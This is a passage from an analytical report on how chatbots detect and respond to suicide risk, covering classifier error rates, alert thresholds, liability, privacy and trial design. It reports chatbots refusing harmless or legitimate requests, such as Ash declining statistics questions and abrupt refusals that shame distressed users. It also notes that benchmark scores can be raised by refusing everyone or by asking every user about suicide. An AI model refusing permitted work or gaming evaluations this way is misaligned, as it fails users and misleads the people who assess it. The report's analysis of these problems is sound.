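Stamatis and colleagues describe this as a failure rate of 0.38%, or three in 800. But the 800 include 264 conversations in which the psychologists found no sign of risk. Among the 80 confirmed cases that the classifier missed, the rate is nearly 4%. That is still a good result for the chatbot, but the classifier did less well. It found at most 85% of the genuine cases in the audit, assuming all 456 conversations it caught were genuine. Training the chatbot to respond well, which is a default, made up for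 most of what the classifier missed.

To check for cases the software judge had missed, the team drew 600 of the 20,000 conversations at random, and clinicians read them without knowing which ones it had flagged. The clinicians found suicidal thoughts or self-injury in six. The judge had flagged all six and five others, so its positive predictive value was 54.5%. It had not flagged 589 of the 594 conversations without such content, so its specificity was 99.16%.

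With only six cases, the 95% confidence interval for the judge's sensitivity runs from 54% to 100%, so the judge may miss almost half of such conversations. The paper also reports that at most about 0.5% of all conversations contained a sign of risk and received no crisis resources. Since only 1% of all conversations contained a sign of risk, up to about half of those may have received no crisis resources.

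Risk may also have been easier to detect in this audit than elsewhere. Everyone in it had chosen to use a mental health app and agreed to share their conversations for research, and such people may be franker than most. Most of the authors also work for Ash's maker, and the transcripts are private, so outsiders cannot check them.

False alarms also quickly used up reviewers' time in the audit. In September, psychologists reviewed any conversation that the classifier had missed but the judge had flagged in at least one of its four readings. That produced more false alarms than they could keep reviewing, so in December the judge had to flag a conversation at least three times. A chatbot with hundreds of millions of users would produce more than reviewers could handle much sooner.

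### The same accuracy among 800 million users

If the true cases are the 0.15% of ChatGPT's 800 million weekly users in OpenAI's estimate, and a detector with this accuracy misses none of them, it would correctly flag 1.2 million people. It would also wrongly flag 0.84% of the other 798.8 million, or 6.7 million people. The positive predictive value would be 1.2 divided by 7.9, or about 15%.

The detector is no worse than it was on Ash, where more than half of its flags were right, but true cases are rarer on ChatGPT. About 1% of Ash's conversations contained a true case, compared with 0.15% of ChatGPT's users. The predictive value also depends heavily on specificity, which could not be estimated precisely from the 600 conversations. Across the 95% confidence interval for specificity, from 98.1% to 99.7%, the predictive value ranges from 7% to 33%. Specificity would have to reach 99.85% for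 half of the flags to be right.

This illustration treats conversations as users, but someone who has several conversations in a week could be wrongly flagged in any of them. If each conversation had an independent 0.84% chance of a false flag, a person who had ten would have an 8% chance of at least one. If everyone had ten, the detector would wrongly flag about 65 million people a week.

Other features of the illustration make it too pessimistic. Most ChatGPT conversations are about things like spreadsheets and recipes, which a detector can rule out more easily than conversations on a mental health app. The two sources also define a case differently. OpenAI's 0.15% covers explicit signs of planning or intent, while the judge in the audit looked for any suicidal thoughts or self-injury. Some of the 6.7 million would therefore be people with less explicit thoughts, who might welcome a kind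 reply or a helpline number.

A second check could also remove many of the false flags. A second detector that was just as accurate but made entirely unrelated mistakes would leave only about 56,000 of the 6.7 million false flags and raise the predictive value to 96%. Real detectors tend to make the same mistakes, so the gain would be smaller. Human reviewers are more likely to make different mistakes, but they would have to read 7.9 million cases every week.

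Correctly flagging a person does little to predict what they will do. Even if the 1.2 million people had 200 times everyone else's risk, only about 350 of them, or one in 3,400, would die by suicide that week.

### Indirect statements

All of these figures depend on people writing something recognisable. Li, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Language Models Identify Implicit Suicidal Ideation?*, point out that people often express suicidal thoughts in subtle or conflicted ways in private. But most of the existing data come from public forums such as Reddit, where people go to ask for help and tend to be explicit. A detector that does well on those posts may do much worse on Tom's remark about his sister.

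In their audit, Stamatis and colleagues found a user who had explained a private shorthand for suicidal thoughts and levels of danger, and later wrote only in that shorthand. The safety classifier did not flag these messages, but the chatbot interpreted them correctly and gave the user crisis resources.

In other cases, no single remark is alarming, and the danger appears only when several are considered together. Peart, Hafner and Rocher (2026), in *Evaluating safeguarding in multi-turn conversations with AI assistants*, tested this with the help of three community mental health support workers. They wrote an everyday conversation of 21 user messages about things like cooking and replying to a friend. The user mentioned five signs of distress, either all in the last message or spread across the conversation, depending on the version. The nine scenarios covered depression, psychosis and domestic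 abuse. In the depression scenario, the signs included sleeping badly, eating little and withdrawing from other people.

Two of the support workers decided how strongly a chatbot should respond in each scenario, from gently suggesting support to putting the task aside. They expected almost the same response in both versions. The table shows how often each model's final reply met their standard.

| Model | Signs together | Signs spread out |
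|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 97% | 87% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 68% | 59% |
| GPT-5.5 | 59% | 3% |
| Grok 4.3 | 41% | 3% |
| DeepSeek V4 | 39% | 6% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 26% | 4% |

In the 97% of conversations where GPT-5.5 fell short of what the support workers wanted, it still at least suggested support 71% of the time. Grok 4.3, by contrast, did not acknowledge the distress at all in 57% of conversations. The study measured only replies, so a model may sometimes have detected the pattern but carried on with the task. Peart and colleagues also ran the models without the instructions, filters and memory of a finished app. The scripted user could not answer if a model asked how they were.

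Most of the models did much better when they received all the signs at once. A company could therefore have software collect worrying remarks from different chats and assess them together, which is roughly the purpose of OpenAI's safety summaries. OpenAI calls recognising risk that emerges over time "a difficult, long-term challenge".

Some signs of risk never appear in a message. *It Is the Journey, Not the Destination*, a viewpoint article on chatbots and mental health, argues that a person can deteriorate through compulsive use, lost sleep and withdrawal from other people while every chatbot reply looks acceptable. A company could see that someone was chatting at four in the morning, but night-shift nurses and parents of newborns also chat at that hour.

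### Long conversations and human clinicians

A language model can also miss a clear statement of suicidal thoughts in a long conversation. In the preregistered study *Conversational trajectory degrades large language model detection of suicidal ideation*, Kalinich, Luccarelli and colleagues (2026) compared 49 language models with eight clinicians. They inserted 400 statements, some of which expressed suicidal thoughts, at different points in five real and three synthetic psychotherapy transcripts, up to 200 turns in. The models and clinicians then judged whether each statement expressed suicidal thoughts.

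The score was F1, which combines sensitivity and predictive value into one number with a maximum of 1. The clinicians averaged 0.86 both at the start of a conversation and after 200 turns. Scores fell as conversations got longer in every model family, including among the largest and newest models, but eight of the nine proprietary models still scored higher than the clinicians after 200 turns. On this narrow task, the best models are therefore at least as good as the clinicians, though less consistent over long conversations.

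When the team tested 12 of the best models at up to 1,500 turns, the loss of accuracy depended on the content of the earlier conversation as well as its length, and was largest when that content was adversarial. Repeating the instructions restored a median of 89% of the lost accuracy in therapy transcripts but only 38% in adversarial ones. Developers can easily automate this repetition to recover some of the lost accuracy.

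An F1 score should not be carried over to ordinary use, because it depends on what share of the test statements are true cases. If half were true cases, a clinician with a sensitivity and specificity of 86% would have an F1 of 0.86. At a base rate of 0.15%, fewer than 1% of the same clinician's flags would be right. The statements in the study may have been harder to judge than most of what people write, but the example shows why matching clinicians is not enough for a system that reads everybody's messages.

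A therapist who hears an ambiguous remark usually asks the patient what it meant. Chatbots can do the same, although some are poor at it. In tests by Vowels and colleagues, prompting models to act more like therapists helped mainly the weaker ones, and giving models more time to reason made no difference on average. If a chatbot asked Tom directly whether he was thinking of suicide, his answer would reveal more than another reading of his message. The chatbot could ask anyone who wrote something similar without first estimating their risk.

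## What errors cost under each strategy

A detector whose flags are correct 15% of the time, as in the ChatGPT illustration, may be accurate enough for one purpose and much too inaccurate for another. A user who doesn't need a helpline number can scroll past it, but mistakenly messaging the user's mother or sending police to the house can do lasting damage. Safer defaults don't involve classifying users, so they have no false positives in the screening sense, but a chatbot that refuses everyone also refuses nurses, novelists and people who have just lost a brother.

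### When a flag is worth acting on

Suppose a flagged user has a probability *p* of being a true case. Let *B* be the benefit of acting on a true case and *C* the cost of acting on a false one, in the same units. On average, acting gains *p* × *B* and costs (1 − *p*) × *C*. The gain is larger than the cost when:

*p* > *C* / (*B* + *C*)

A crisis banner does very little harm to someone who is shown it by mistake. If its benefit to a person in danger (*B*) is 200 times its harm to a person who is not (*C*), the threshold is 1/201, or about 0.5%. An alert to a relative might help more but also does far more harm when it is wrong, so *B* might be only five times *C*, which would put the threshold at 1/6, or about 17%.

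With 15% of its flags correct, the detector reaches thirty times the first test's 0.5% threshold but falls just short of the second's. The company could show a banner to all 7.9 million flagged users, but it should not contact their relatives without another check, such as human review. On the mental health app Ash, where more than half of the flags were correct, the same detector would pass both tests. Even the banner requires some detection, because only 0.15% of all ChatGPT users are true cases in a given week, which is below the first test's threshold.

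These ratios are invented, but health economists have calculated real thresholds in a similar way. Seyedsalehi and Fazel cite an analysis of American primary care in which a safety plan and phone calls were cost-effective if at least 0.8% of flagged patients went on to attempt suicide. For cognitive behavioural therapy, which takes more staff time, the threshold was 1.7%. Those percentages can't be compared with the 15%, because they count attempts instead of suicidal thoughts.

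The rule covers people the detector flags, but screening misses others. Nielssen, Wallace and Large (2017), in *Pokorny's complaint*, describe a 1983 study in which 96.3% of high-risk predictions were wrong and more than half of the suicides occurred in the low-risk group. They conclude that mental health services should try to give every patient adequate care.

If screening misses a vulnerable user but the chatbot's defaults are still safe, the user loses only the extra help. The loss is greater if the company has relaxed those defaults because it trusts its detector. In October 2025, Sam Altman announced that OpenAI had new tools for dealing with serious mental health issues and could therefore "safely relax the restrictions in most cases", according to Public Knowledge's *Kids & Teens Safety Regulations for AI Chatbots Could Backfire*.

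### Alerts to relatives and the police

An alert can reach the wrong person. *Seeking Late Night Life Lines* (Ajmani, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 53 American adults who had turned to a chatbot during a mental health crisis. For 40% of them, the crisis began with a painful event in a relationship, such as a bereavement, an infidelity or a family fight. One respondent's only support was the boyfriend they were having problems with. Another had not come out as LGBTQ+ and expected family and friends to be judgemental. An alert to a partner or parent could have made things worse for either respondent, even though both were in real distress. Trusted Contact reduces this risk by letting users choose the contact, a choice teenagers don't have when alerts go to their parents.

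Involving the police adds to the possible harm. *Understanding Factors Associated with 911 and 988 Use in Mental Health Crises* reports that Americans often call 911 about mental health crises that need no immediate medical care, and that the police response can end in arrests, injuries and shootings. *Exploring the lived experience of receiving mental health crisis care* includes people whose care began when somebody else decided they were at risk. One said that police had beaten and handcuffed them and that they were now very frightened of the police, though two officers had treated them kindly on another occasion. Participants mostly described ambulance crews as caring.

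These accounts do not show how often emergency visits go badly, and a visit can save someone who has already made an attempt. But a chatbot company cannot choose which officers respond. Saltz and Leibowicz add that the danger is greater for minority groups that already face more police violence.

Some fierce critics of the companies also oppose involving the police. In *Making Chatbots Safe For Suicidal Patients* (2025), the psychiatrist Allen Frances accuses OpenAI of putting engagement before safety. He interviews Ursula Whiteside, the psychologist who read Sophie Rottenberg's conversations. Whiteside wants chatbots to refuse all help with methods and to connect users to trained people. She and other specialists wrote to OpenAI and its competitors, urging them to avoid "carceral responses".

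### What people learn not to disclose

The fear of an unwanted response affects people who never receive one. *When the clinician becomes the manager* cites a study of therapy clients who had hidden suicidal thoughts from their therapists. Of these, 70% feared practical consequences, chiefly involuntary hospitalisation, and nearly half said they would be more open if that threat were reduced. In *Non-disclosing youth*, about a quarter of the young people surveyed gave concerns about confidentiality as a reason for not telling a mental health professional about their suicidal thoughts.

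Fear can also distort screening. A patient in *I just held it to myself*, a study of suicidal thoughts around pregnancy and birth, played down her thoughts of self-harm because she expected someone to commit her to hospital once they saw her screening results. She had no plan to act on the thoughts and wanted to try therapy and medication first.

Uncertainty about what will be reported is sometimes enough to make people withhold information. A student quoted in *Exploring Barriers to Crisis Support* was not fully honest with a university counsellor because the student did not know the state's reporting laws. A chatbot company could remove some of this uncertainty by stating exactly what triggers an alert, who reads the conversation and who is told about it. This would reassure some users, but others would learn what to avoid writing.

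Even modest concealment can turn a worthwhile alert into a harmful one. Suppose a detector flags 100 true cases and 400 other people, so 20% of its flags are right. If *B* is five times *C*, the alerts do 500 units of good and 400 of harm. If 20 of the 100 then learn about the alerts and stop mentioning suicide, the good falls to 400 units while the harm stays at 400, leaving no net benefit. Those 20 people also lose whatever good the chatbot's ordinary replies were doing them.

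All this evidence concerns clinicians, who can have a patient admitted to hospital. Users may be less afraid of an alert to a friend they nominated. But many people chose a chatbot to avoid other people's reactions. In the survey by Ajmani and colleagues, a third of respondents had feared judgement and about a quarter had not wanted to burden anyone.

### What defaults cost

The same rule applies to refusing everyone who asks a chatbot for details of a suicide method, except that *p* is now the share of them who would be harmed by the answer and safe without it. If that share is one in 5,000, refusing is right when protecting that one person is worth more than the inconvenience to the other 4,999. The inconvenience will be minor for most of them, since a novelist can write the scene without the details, and a doctor or toxicologist has professional references.

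A refusal may do more harm to someone whose brother has died and who wants to understand the coroner's report. If a chatbot refuses and gives her a helpline number, it treats her grief as a threat to her own life. It can answer much of what she wants to know, such as what a finding means, without describing how to repeat the act. Researchers have a similar problem when a model avoids the whole subject, as Ash did when it declined harmless questions about statistics. In both cases, the harm comes mostly from a default that is broader than it needs to be.

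People in distress are the most likely to be hurt by a clumsy refusal. In *Beyond the Single Turn*, Tang, Qian and colleagues (2026) surveyed 32 people who used chatbots for mental health support and 21 mental health professionals, then interviewed 16 of the 53. One user remembered feeling ashamed when a chatbot told her a subject was inappropriate. Another was describing how alcohol affected him as he got older when the chatbot said it could not give medical advice. He no longer felt it was on his side and began to wonder what would happen to the information he had shared. One professional warned that a person who already felt hopeless might conclude that "even the AI doesn't want to help me".

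Ni and Yang named this kind of injury "abrupt refusal secondary harm" in *Even GPT Can Reject Me* (2025). They argue that a refusal meant to prevent physical harm can cause psychological harm, which may then increase the physical danger. This sequence is plausible, but its frequency is unknown.

Participants in the survey by Tang and colleagues had milder views than these stories suggest. They rated examples of refusals from 1 (extremely harmful) to 7 (extremely helpful), with 4 as the midpoint. The average was 3.64 among users and 4.07 among professionals. Together, the two groups expected the effects to be worse in the first few hours (3.49) than over the longer term (4.07). The examples came from news stories and Reddit posts, which are mostly complaints, so typical refusals may be less harmful than the ones they rated. One man, who lived ten minutes from a hospital and a crisis centre,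 was angry when ChatGPT told him to seek help but later decided that the advice had been right.

A company can reduce these harms while still refusing. Users in the study preferred wording that blamed the software's limits instead of the person. One liked a message in which Replika apologised that it was still learning to talk about a topic. Another suggestion was a message saying that the chatbot was unreliable on a subject but that the user could keep writing.

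### After the helpline number

None of the 53 people surveyed by Ajmani and colleagues reported contacting a helpline after the conversation, even when the chatbot had repeatedly told them to. One gave up in frustration and went to sleep. But 60% did something else that clinicians would recommend, such as using a coping skill the chatbot had suggested (22%), seeking professional care (20%) or talking to someone they knew (18%). The sample was small, the volunteers mostly liked chatbots, and only four had been actively suicidal at the time. The result suggests that few people use helpline numbers, but it does not prove that the numbers are useless.

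The case for the banner is weaker if few people call. Suppose the company set *B* at 200 times *C* by assuming that everyone in danger would call. If only one in 50 does, and the others get nothing from the banner, *B* falls to four times *C* and the threshold rises from 0.5% to 20%. The 15% detector would then fail even this test. The company would gain more from finding out how many people call than from making small improvements to the detector.

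The chatbot's response after someone declines a referral may therefore matter more than the referral itself. *What do AI chatbots do after users decline therapeutic redirection* (Nepal, Heo and colleagues, 2026) tested how chatbots respond, using 2,550 scripted conversations with 17 chatbots in September 2026. A simulated user disclosed suicidal thoughts, declined every suggestion of outside help up to ten times, and then changed the subject to medieval history.

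All 17 chatbots recommended outside help, nearly always in the first reply, but they differed widely in how they responded to refusals. Claude Opus 5.5 almost always dropped the recommendation after one refusal, while Gemini 3.7 Flash usually repeated it through all ten refusals. In the five product lines where the team could compare two versions, the newer version stopped recommending help after fewer refusals.

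Neither extreme of persistence looks good. The chatbots that gave up soonest were the most likely to present themselves as the user's source of support (the correlation with persistence was −0.80), which is the opposite of what gatekeeper training teaches. The most persistent chatbot, Gemini 3.7 Flash, mostly repeated the referral by rote. After the change of subject, it asked about the user's safety in only 0.7% of its replies, compared with 90.7% for GPT-5.6 Luna. The four Claude models rarely repeated the referral but asked about safety in nearly every reply while the user was refusing help.

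Of 8,818 chatbot replies that urged the user to get help, only 2% asked what was stopping the user. Someone who fears the police needs a different answer from someone who cannot afford a therapist, and neither benefits from seeing the same phone number again. Nepal and colleagues tested the models without the extra instructions a finished app would include, and the user in their tests never explained a refusal, though a real person might. They acknowledge that nobody knows how persistent a chatbot should be.

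### Removing refusals is not enough

Goel, Shimgekar and colleagues (2026) found in *Risk and Refusal* that training models to refuse less does not by itself make their replies safer, even if refusals can hurt people in distress. They gave eight models about 3,250 social media posts that expressed suicidal thoughts or described self-harm. One automated judge recorded whether each reply refused to engage, and another checked the reply for 29 faults, including inattention, stigma, inaccurate information and uncritical agreement.

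With no special instructions, the models produced at least one fault in 18% to 64% of replies to posts from a Reddit forum about suicide. The main cause was inattention to what the person had disclosed. Refusal also contributed, but mostly in a few models. Phi-4-mini, a small model from Microsoft, refused or deflected 21% to 28% of the posts, depending on the dataset, while most of the other models rarely did.

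The team then tried three changes. The first gave the models labels describing the signs of risk in each post, as a screening system might. Refusals fell, but on the Reddit posts the share of faulty replies rose significantly in four models and fell significantly in none. For Llama-3.1-8B, refusals of all kinds fell from 12.9% to 1.2%, while faulty replies rose from 55.5% to 71.8%. Some models that now engaged with the person suggested irrelevant or unreliable sources of help. Results on the other two datasets were mixed, so a correct flag does not guarantee a better reply.

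The second change was to the models' internal workings. Researchers can find a pattern of activity associated with refusal by comparing how a model processes harmful and harmless instructions. Goel and colleagues identified this pattern without using any examples about suicide, then removed it from Phi-4-mini and Llama-3.1-8B. Both models then gave almost no outright refusals. But faulty replies became more common in five of the six comparisons, and both models acknowledged the risk of suicide less often. In Phi-4-mini, the share of faulty replies on the Reddit sample rose from 45% to 71%.

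The third change, a three-level protocol written with clinicians, worked much better. At the highest level, for a person in crisis, the chatbot says plainly that it is worried and acknowledges the distress in a sentence or two. It then gives emergency and crisis line details, encourages the person to contact someone who can be with them, and asks whether they are safe. At the middle level, it asks gently about suicidal thoughts and may suggest a simple way of coping. At the lowest level, it helps with what the person asked and does not bring up suicide unless the post gives it reason to.

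This protocol significantly reduced faulty replies in 22 of 24 comparisons, and refusals also fell in the models that had refused most. With the labels added, all 24 comparisons improved, and between 1.9% and 6.6% of replies were faulty. When the team partly restored Phi-4-mini's tendency to refuse while keeping the protocol, refusals on the Reddit sample rose from 1.7% to 10.5% but faulty replies stayed below 4%, so the improvement did not come only from refusing less.

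The protocol probably helps less than the measured improvement suggests. The same team wrote the protocol and adapted the list of faults, so models may score better on the list simply for following the protocol. Most of the models were small, the test covered only single replies, and no suicidal person judged the results. Still, the protocol is easy to adopt. It gives people a crisis number, so it is compatible with state laws that require referral, and it works from the current message without labelling anyone's account.

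### Whether liability makes chatbots worse

Companies may prefer a blunt referral because it is easier to defend in court. Miers and Yeh expect liability to produce more of these referrals and more ended conversations. They argue that current regulation assumes chatbot companies must prevent suicide, which nobody can do reliably. Any conversation about mental health could then become evidence in a lawsuit, and work on better detection or more helpful conversations would only increase a company's legal exposure. They therefore suggest a liability shield for companies that try to improve.

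Techdirt's *More Liability Will Make AI Chatbots Worse At Preventing Suicide* supports this with a precedent. Under *Stratton Oakmont v. Prodigy*, an early internet court ruling, online services that moderated users' posts faced more liability than those that didn't. Section 230, the American law that protects platforms from liability for users' posts, removed that penalty for moderating. Techdirt wants a similar but narrower protection for chatbots, one that would still allow rules against posing as a licensed therapist.

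Supporters of company liability reply that the market rewards the wrong behaviour. The Capitol Forum's *It’s Time to Hold AI Companies Liable* cites a study in which people preferred flattering chatbots and were more likely to plan to use them again, even though the flattery made their behaviour worse. A company that makes its chatbot less flattering may therefore lose users. Sharkey (2024) argues in *Products Liability for Artificial Intelligence* that liability for avoidable harm encourages safer design from the start. Gordon-Tapiero proposes in *A Liability Framework for AI Companions* that courts could gradually work out what counts as a defect.

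*We need to be able to sue AI companies*, published in The Argument, reports a poll in which 79% of respondents thought companies should definitely or probably be liable when following a chatbot's advice leads to harm. It rejects the industry's comparison of AI to an electric motor because a consumer chatbot is the result of thousands of design decisions. But it concedes that if companies were liable for all medical advice, chatbots would stop giving it, even though their advice to go to an emergency room has saved lives.

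Under the threshold rule, both sides can be right, because liability for missed cases alone produces too many alerts and referrals, and no liability produces too few. The right threshold for alerting a relative is 17%. A company that can lose a lawsuit over every missed case, but bears only a tenth of the harm from a false alarm, will act at about 2%. With no liability, it might bear a tenth of the harm from a false alarm and gain only a hundredth of the benefit of helping someone, so it would wait until it was 67% sure.

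The record so far partly supports Miers and Yeh. Mathias Habib's family complains that ChatGPT neither ended the conversation nor alerted emergency services, and a company that feared more such suits might start doing both. Character.AI stopped open-ended chat for minors after the *Garcia* suit, the kind of withdrawal Miers and Yeh predict. But Nepal and colleagues ran their test eight months after California's referral law took effect and found little sign of chatbots trying to end conversations. All but the three most persistent chatbots offered to keep talking in at least 82.5% of their replies to refusals. The universal referrals in that test are not evidence of overuse either, because every simulated user had disclosed suicidal thoughts.

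In a negligence case, a company can argue that it took reasonable care, and a tested clinical protocol would help it do so. Abandoning a suicidal user would be hard to defend as reasonable care. This argument helps less under strict liability, because a careful company can still sell a defective product. Public Knowledge, a digital rights group, wants companies to be accountable for harm to any user but warns against making the original developer responsible for everything. OpenAI can afford an occasional lawsuit, but a small team that publishes an open model may have no insurance and no control over how others use the model.

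### Detection duties and health-privacy law

Privacy law gives companies a reason to care about false alarms. To detect suicidal thoughts, software has to infer something about a person's mental health, and some states protect that inference as health data. Hanson cites Washington's My Health My Data Act and Connecticut's general privacy law, which both heavily restrict the use of inferred health data. Both states have also passed laws requiring chatbot operators to respond to suicidal users. An operator in Washington will therefore have to look for signs of suicidal thinking while another law limits how it can use what it infers.

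The conflict also affects the data developers need to build better detectors. Removing names, dates and places from clinical records can also remove the context that gives a remark its meaning. If developers keep that context, someone may be able to use a powerful model to identify the writer. Laws such as Vermont's H 814 let people withdraw their consent, and people with suicidal thoughts may be especially likely to do so. A detector trained on the remaining data could then be worst at recognising them.

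Many of the state laws also require operators to report how many users they refer to crisis services. Hanson points out that models often miss vague or passive suicidal thoughts, so the totals will be too low. They will also include false alarms. A regulator who sees referrals double cannot tell whether the company found more people in danger or lowered its threshold.

Saltz and Leibowicz note that chatbots have no equivalent of the American rules on medical confidentiality, and that users often cannot tell how long a company keeps what they disclose. A mistaken flag that only triggers a banner may affect the user for a minute, but one stored in an account can affect how the chatbot treats them for months, and a data breach could expose it. Screening over several conversations requires a record, while the software behind a banner can react to a message without storing anything, although even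 that brief inference may fall under privacy laws.

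## How the effect on self-harm could be measured

No study has shown whether safer defaults or screening prevents deaths, and the obstacles are mostly practical. Suicides are rare, and the companies that store the conversations don't have the death records. When a user dies, the company sees only an inactive account, which could also mean that the user took a break or switched to a competitor. A death certificate gives the cause of death but doesn't record chatbot use. Companies also change their models faster than anyone can study them. Nepal and colleagues audited 17 chatbots within a single month, and six of those were released during the audit. According to Saltz and Leibowicz, companies share little of what they learn from their own data because of legal and competitive concerns.

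### How many users a trial would need

Suppose a company gives a new safeguard to one randomly chosen group of users, withholds it from another, and counts the suicides in both for a year. If the yearly suicide rate is *p*₁ without the safeguard and *p*₂ with it, each group needs this many people:

*n* = (*z*₁ + *z*₂)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

The two *z* values depend on how sure the researchers want to be. With *z*₁ at 1.96, a safeguard with no effect has a 5% chance of appearing to make a difference (the 5% significance level). With *z*₂ at 0.84, the study has an 80% chance of detecting the effect of a safeguard that works as well as expected (80% power). Together, these values make the first term 7.85.

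At 9 suicides per 100,000 people a year, a 10% fall would bring the rate down to 8.1. Each group would then need 7.85 × 0.000171 / 0.000009², or about 16.6 million people. Roughly 1,490 people would die by suicide in one group and 1,340 in the other. The table gives the same calculation for other effect sizes and populations, using the yearly risks that Spittal and colleagues assumed for people who have been to hospital after self-harm.

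| Outcome and group | Yearly rate | Fall to detect | People needed per group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suicide, all users | 0.009% | One third | 1.3 million |
| Suicide, all users | 0.009% | 10% | 16.6 million |
| Suicide, all users | 0.009% | 5% | 68 million |
| Suicide, all users | 0.009% | 1% | 1.7 billion |
| Suicide after hospital treatment for self-harm | 2% | 10% | 73,000 |
| Repeat self-harm after hospital treatment for self-harm | 16% | 10% | 7,900 |

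The formula squares the difference between the rates, so detecting an effect a tenth as large takes about a hundred times as many people. A fall of a third, like the one that followed Britain's change of gas supply, would be fairly easy to detect, but a chatbot default is unlikely to have so large an effect. If chatbots made a decisive difference in 5% of their users' suicides, and a default prevented a fifth of those, suicides among users would fall by 1%, and no chatbot has enough users for a trial to detect that.

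The largest companies could run a trial big enough to detect a 10% effect, since the 33 million people required are about 4% of ChatGPT's 800 million weekly users in 2025. But someone would have to find out which of those people had died. Displacement also increases the number of people needed. If enough users who meet the safeguard go elsewhere to halve its benefit, the 10% fall becomes 5% and each group needs 68 million people.

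A smaller trial would be hard to interpret. If each group had a million people and the safeguard reduced deaths by 10%, about 90 people would die in the group without it and 81 in the group with it. Chance alone often produces a gap of that size. A company that found no difference in such a trial could not conclude that its safeguard had failed, and a company that found nine fewer deaths should not advertise the result.

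Trials among people already at high risk need far fewer participants, so researchers could have evidence for screening and follow-up before they have it for defaults, even if defaults save more lives. Testing defaults on high-risk users as well would partly correct this. Researchers would have to identify those users before the trial began, because a new default might change what people write and therefore whom the software flags.

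### Benchmark scores

Because deaths are hard to count, developers rely on surrogate outcomes, which are easier to measure. The most common is a benchmark score, the share of a fixed set of test conversations in which the chatbot's replies meet some standard. Peart and colleagues cite Anthropic's report that Claude Opus 4.5 responded appropriately in 86% of conversations about suicide and self-harm, compared with 56% for Opus 4.1.

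The 30-point gain is a large improvement in replies, but it can't be converted into lives saved because nobody knows how often a bad reply leads to self-harm. A score can also rise for the wrong reason, since a model can avoid every dangerous answer on the 30-question tests by refusing everybody. Benchmarks of this kind favour defaults because they measure the chatbot's replies and don't count a counsellor's phone call the next day.

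### Simulated patients

Simulated patients, like those in K-Bench, test a chatbot over a whole conversation instead of a single answer. In *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response*, Bentley, Belli and colleagues (2026) checked one such test, VERA-MH (Validation of Ethical and Responsible AI in Mental Health), against human judgement. They generated 90 conversations between simulated users and three chatbots (GPT-4o, GPT-5 and a preview of Gemini 3 Pro). Three clinicians and an automated judge rated each conversation on whether the chatbot noticed possible risk, asked about it, guided the person to human care, was supportive, and kept within the limits of what an AI should do.

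On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce, the clinicians scored 0.77 with one another and the judge scored 0.81 with their majority view, which is good for such a subjective task. But the judge missed between 15% and 23% of the cases that most clinicians had put in the worst category, "high potential for harm", depending on which language model was used. When two clinicians disagreed, the most common split was between that category and "best practice", which suggests that the standard is unsettled in places.

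Agreement with clinicians also does not show that fewer users of higher-scoring chatbots harm themselves. Bentley and colleagues acknowledge that they do not know whether the results apply to real users. The test had only ten user profiles, all adults, and the clinicians found the simulated users' writing only somewhat realistic. The clinicians' ratings of how openly a user disclosed risk matched the researchers' instructions just 36.5% of the time, which matters because guarded users are the hardest to recognise. All the authors work for and hold equity in Spring Health, which developed VERA-MH, and the clinicians were also its employees.

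A higher score under the scoring rules could be misleading. A chatbot gets the worst rating for missing a sign of risk, but only a "suboptimal" rating for flagging risk where there is none. That is sensible in a test where most of the simulated users are at some risk. But among ordinary users, of whom perhaps 0.15% show explicit signs in a week, a developer could raise the score by having the chatbot ask almost everyone about suicide.

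Part of the VERA-MH score is for recognising risk, which screening also requires. But overall it favours defaults and message-triggered responses, because it doesn't assess anything a human might do after the conversation.

### Multi-turn safeguarding tests

The November 2026 test by Peart and colleagues spread signs of distress through an everyday conversation. This comes closer to measuring what screening needs, but none of the test's scenarios is about self-harm itself.

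Each model's result is the strength of its final reply on a five-step scale, from ignoring the distress to putting safety before the task. The pass rate depends heavily on where the pass mark is set. When the signs were spread out, DeepSeek V4 at least gently suggested support in 68% of conversations but met the support workers' standard in 6%. The format of the messages also affects the result. Peart and colleagues cite a study that gave three assistants the same messages in different formats. The assistants intervened appropriately 42% of the time when the messages came separately, 50% when they came as a conversation, and 88% when they came all in one prompt.

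A developer could improve its score by training a chatbot to recommend a doctor at the end of every long chat. Users would soon learn to ignore the advice, and harm might not change. The test includes a control conversation with no signs of distress, which could reveal this behavior. A company that publishes its score should therefore also publish how often its model raised concerns in the control. The scale also does not distinguish a kind suggestion from a cold one of the same strength.

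### Referral counts and incident reports

According to Hanson, policymakers hope to judge whether safeguards work by looking at the referral totals that many state laws require. These totals measure how often a chatbot referred someone to a crisis service, not whether the person got help.

The audit by Nepal and colleagues shows that referral totals can reveal little. All 17 chatbots referred every simulated user, so a count of users referred would make them look identical. A count of individual referrals would be misleading because it includes repeats. Before the simulated user changed the subject, Gemini 3.7 Flash made about 11 referrals per conversation and Claude Opus 5.5 made about one, so Gemini would appear to have done eleven times as much for the same number of people.

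Referral counts favour detection over prevention. If a safer default kept some conversations from turning to suicide, referrals would fall, and the company might seem to have stopped looking for users at risk. Referrals would also fall if users learned to hide their suicidal thoughts. A more useful report would give referrals per 100,000 users, the share of referred users who contacted the service, and the number of missed cases in a random sample of unflagged conversations.

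AI incident databases are compiled mostly from news stories. A raw count of their entries mixes together how dangerous a system is, how many people use it and how readily anyone reports the harm, as Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026) point out in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*. They tried to separate these factors for American conversations in which a chatbot encouraged suicidal thoughts or self-harm, or failed to discourage them. One database had two matching entries for 2024 and 12 for 2025. Another had one case in 2024 and three in 2025, after the researchers removed duplicates and general reports.

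Those numbers were too small to use, so Mengesha and colleagues built an estimate from published statistics. They estimated that conversations in which Americans sought support over suicidal thoughts or self-harm rose from about 4 million to 12 million, and badly handled ones from 2.4 million to 4 million, so the share handled badly fell from 60% to about 33%. Separating the rate from the total is useful, but the fall in the rate comes from OpenAI's own scores on difficult test conversations, which they applied to every chatbot. The estimate is essentially a benchmark score multiplied by the number of users, and it counts a bad reply as "harm" whatever the user did next.

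### Chatbot use in psychiatric records and surveys

Studies of real people avoid some of these problems. In the best-known one, researchers in Denmark searched the records of nearly 54,000 psychiatric patients for words such as "chatbot" and "ChatGPT". They found 38 patients whose chatbot use seemed to have had harmful consequences, according to Aarhus University's *New research*.

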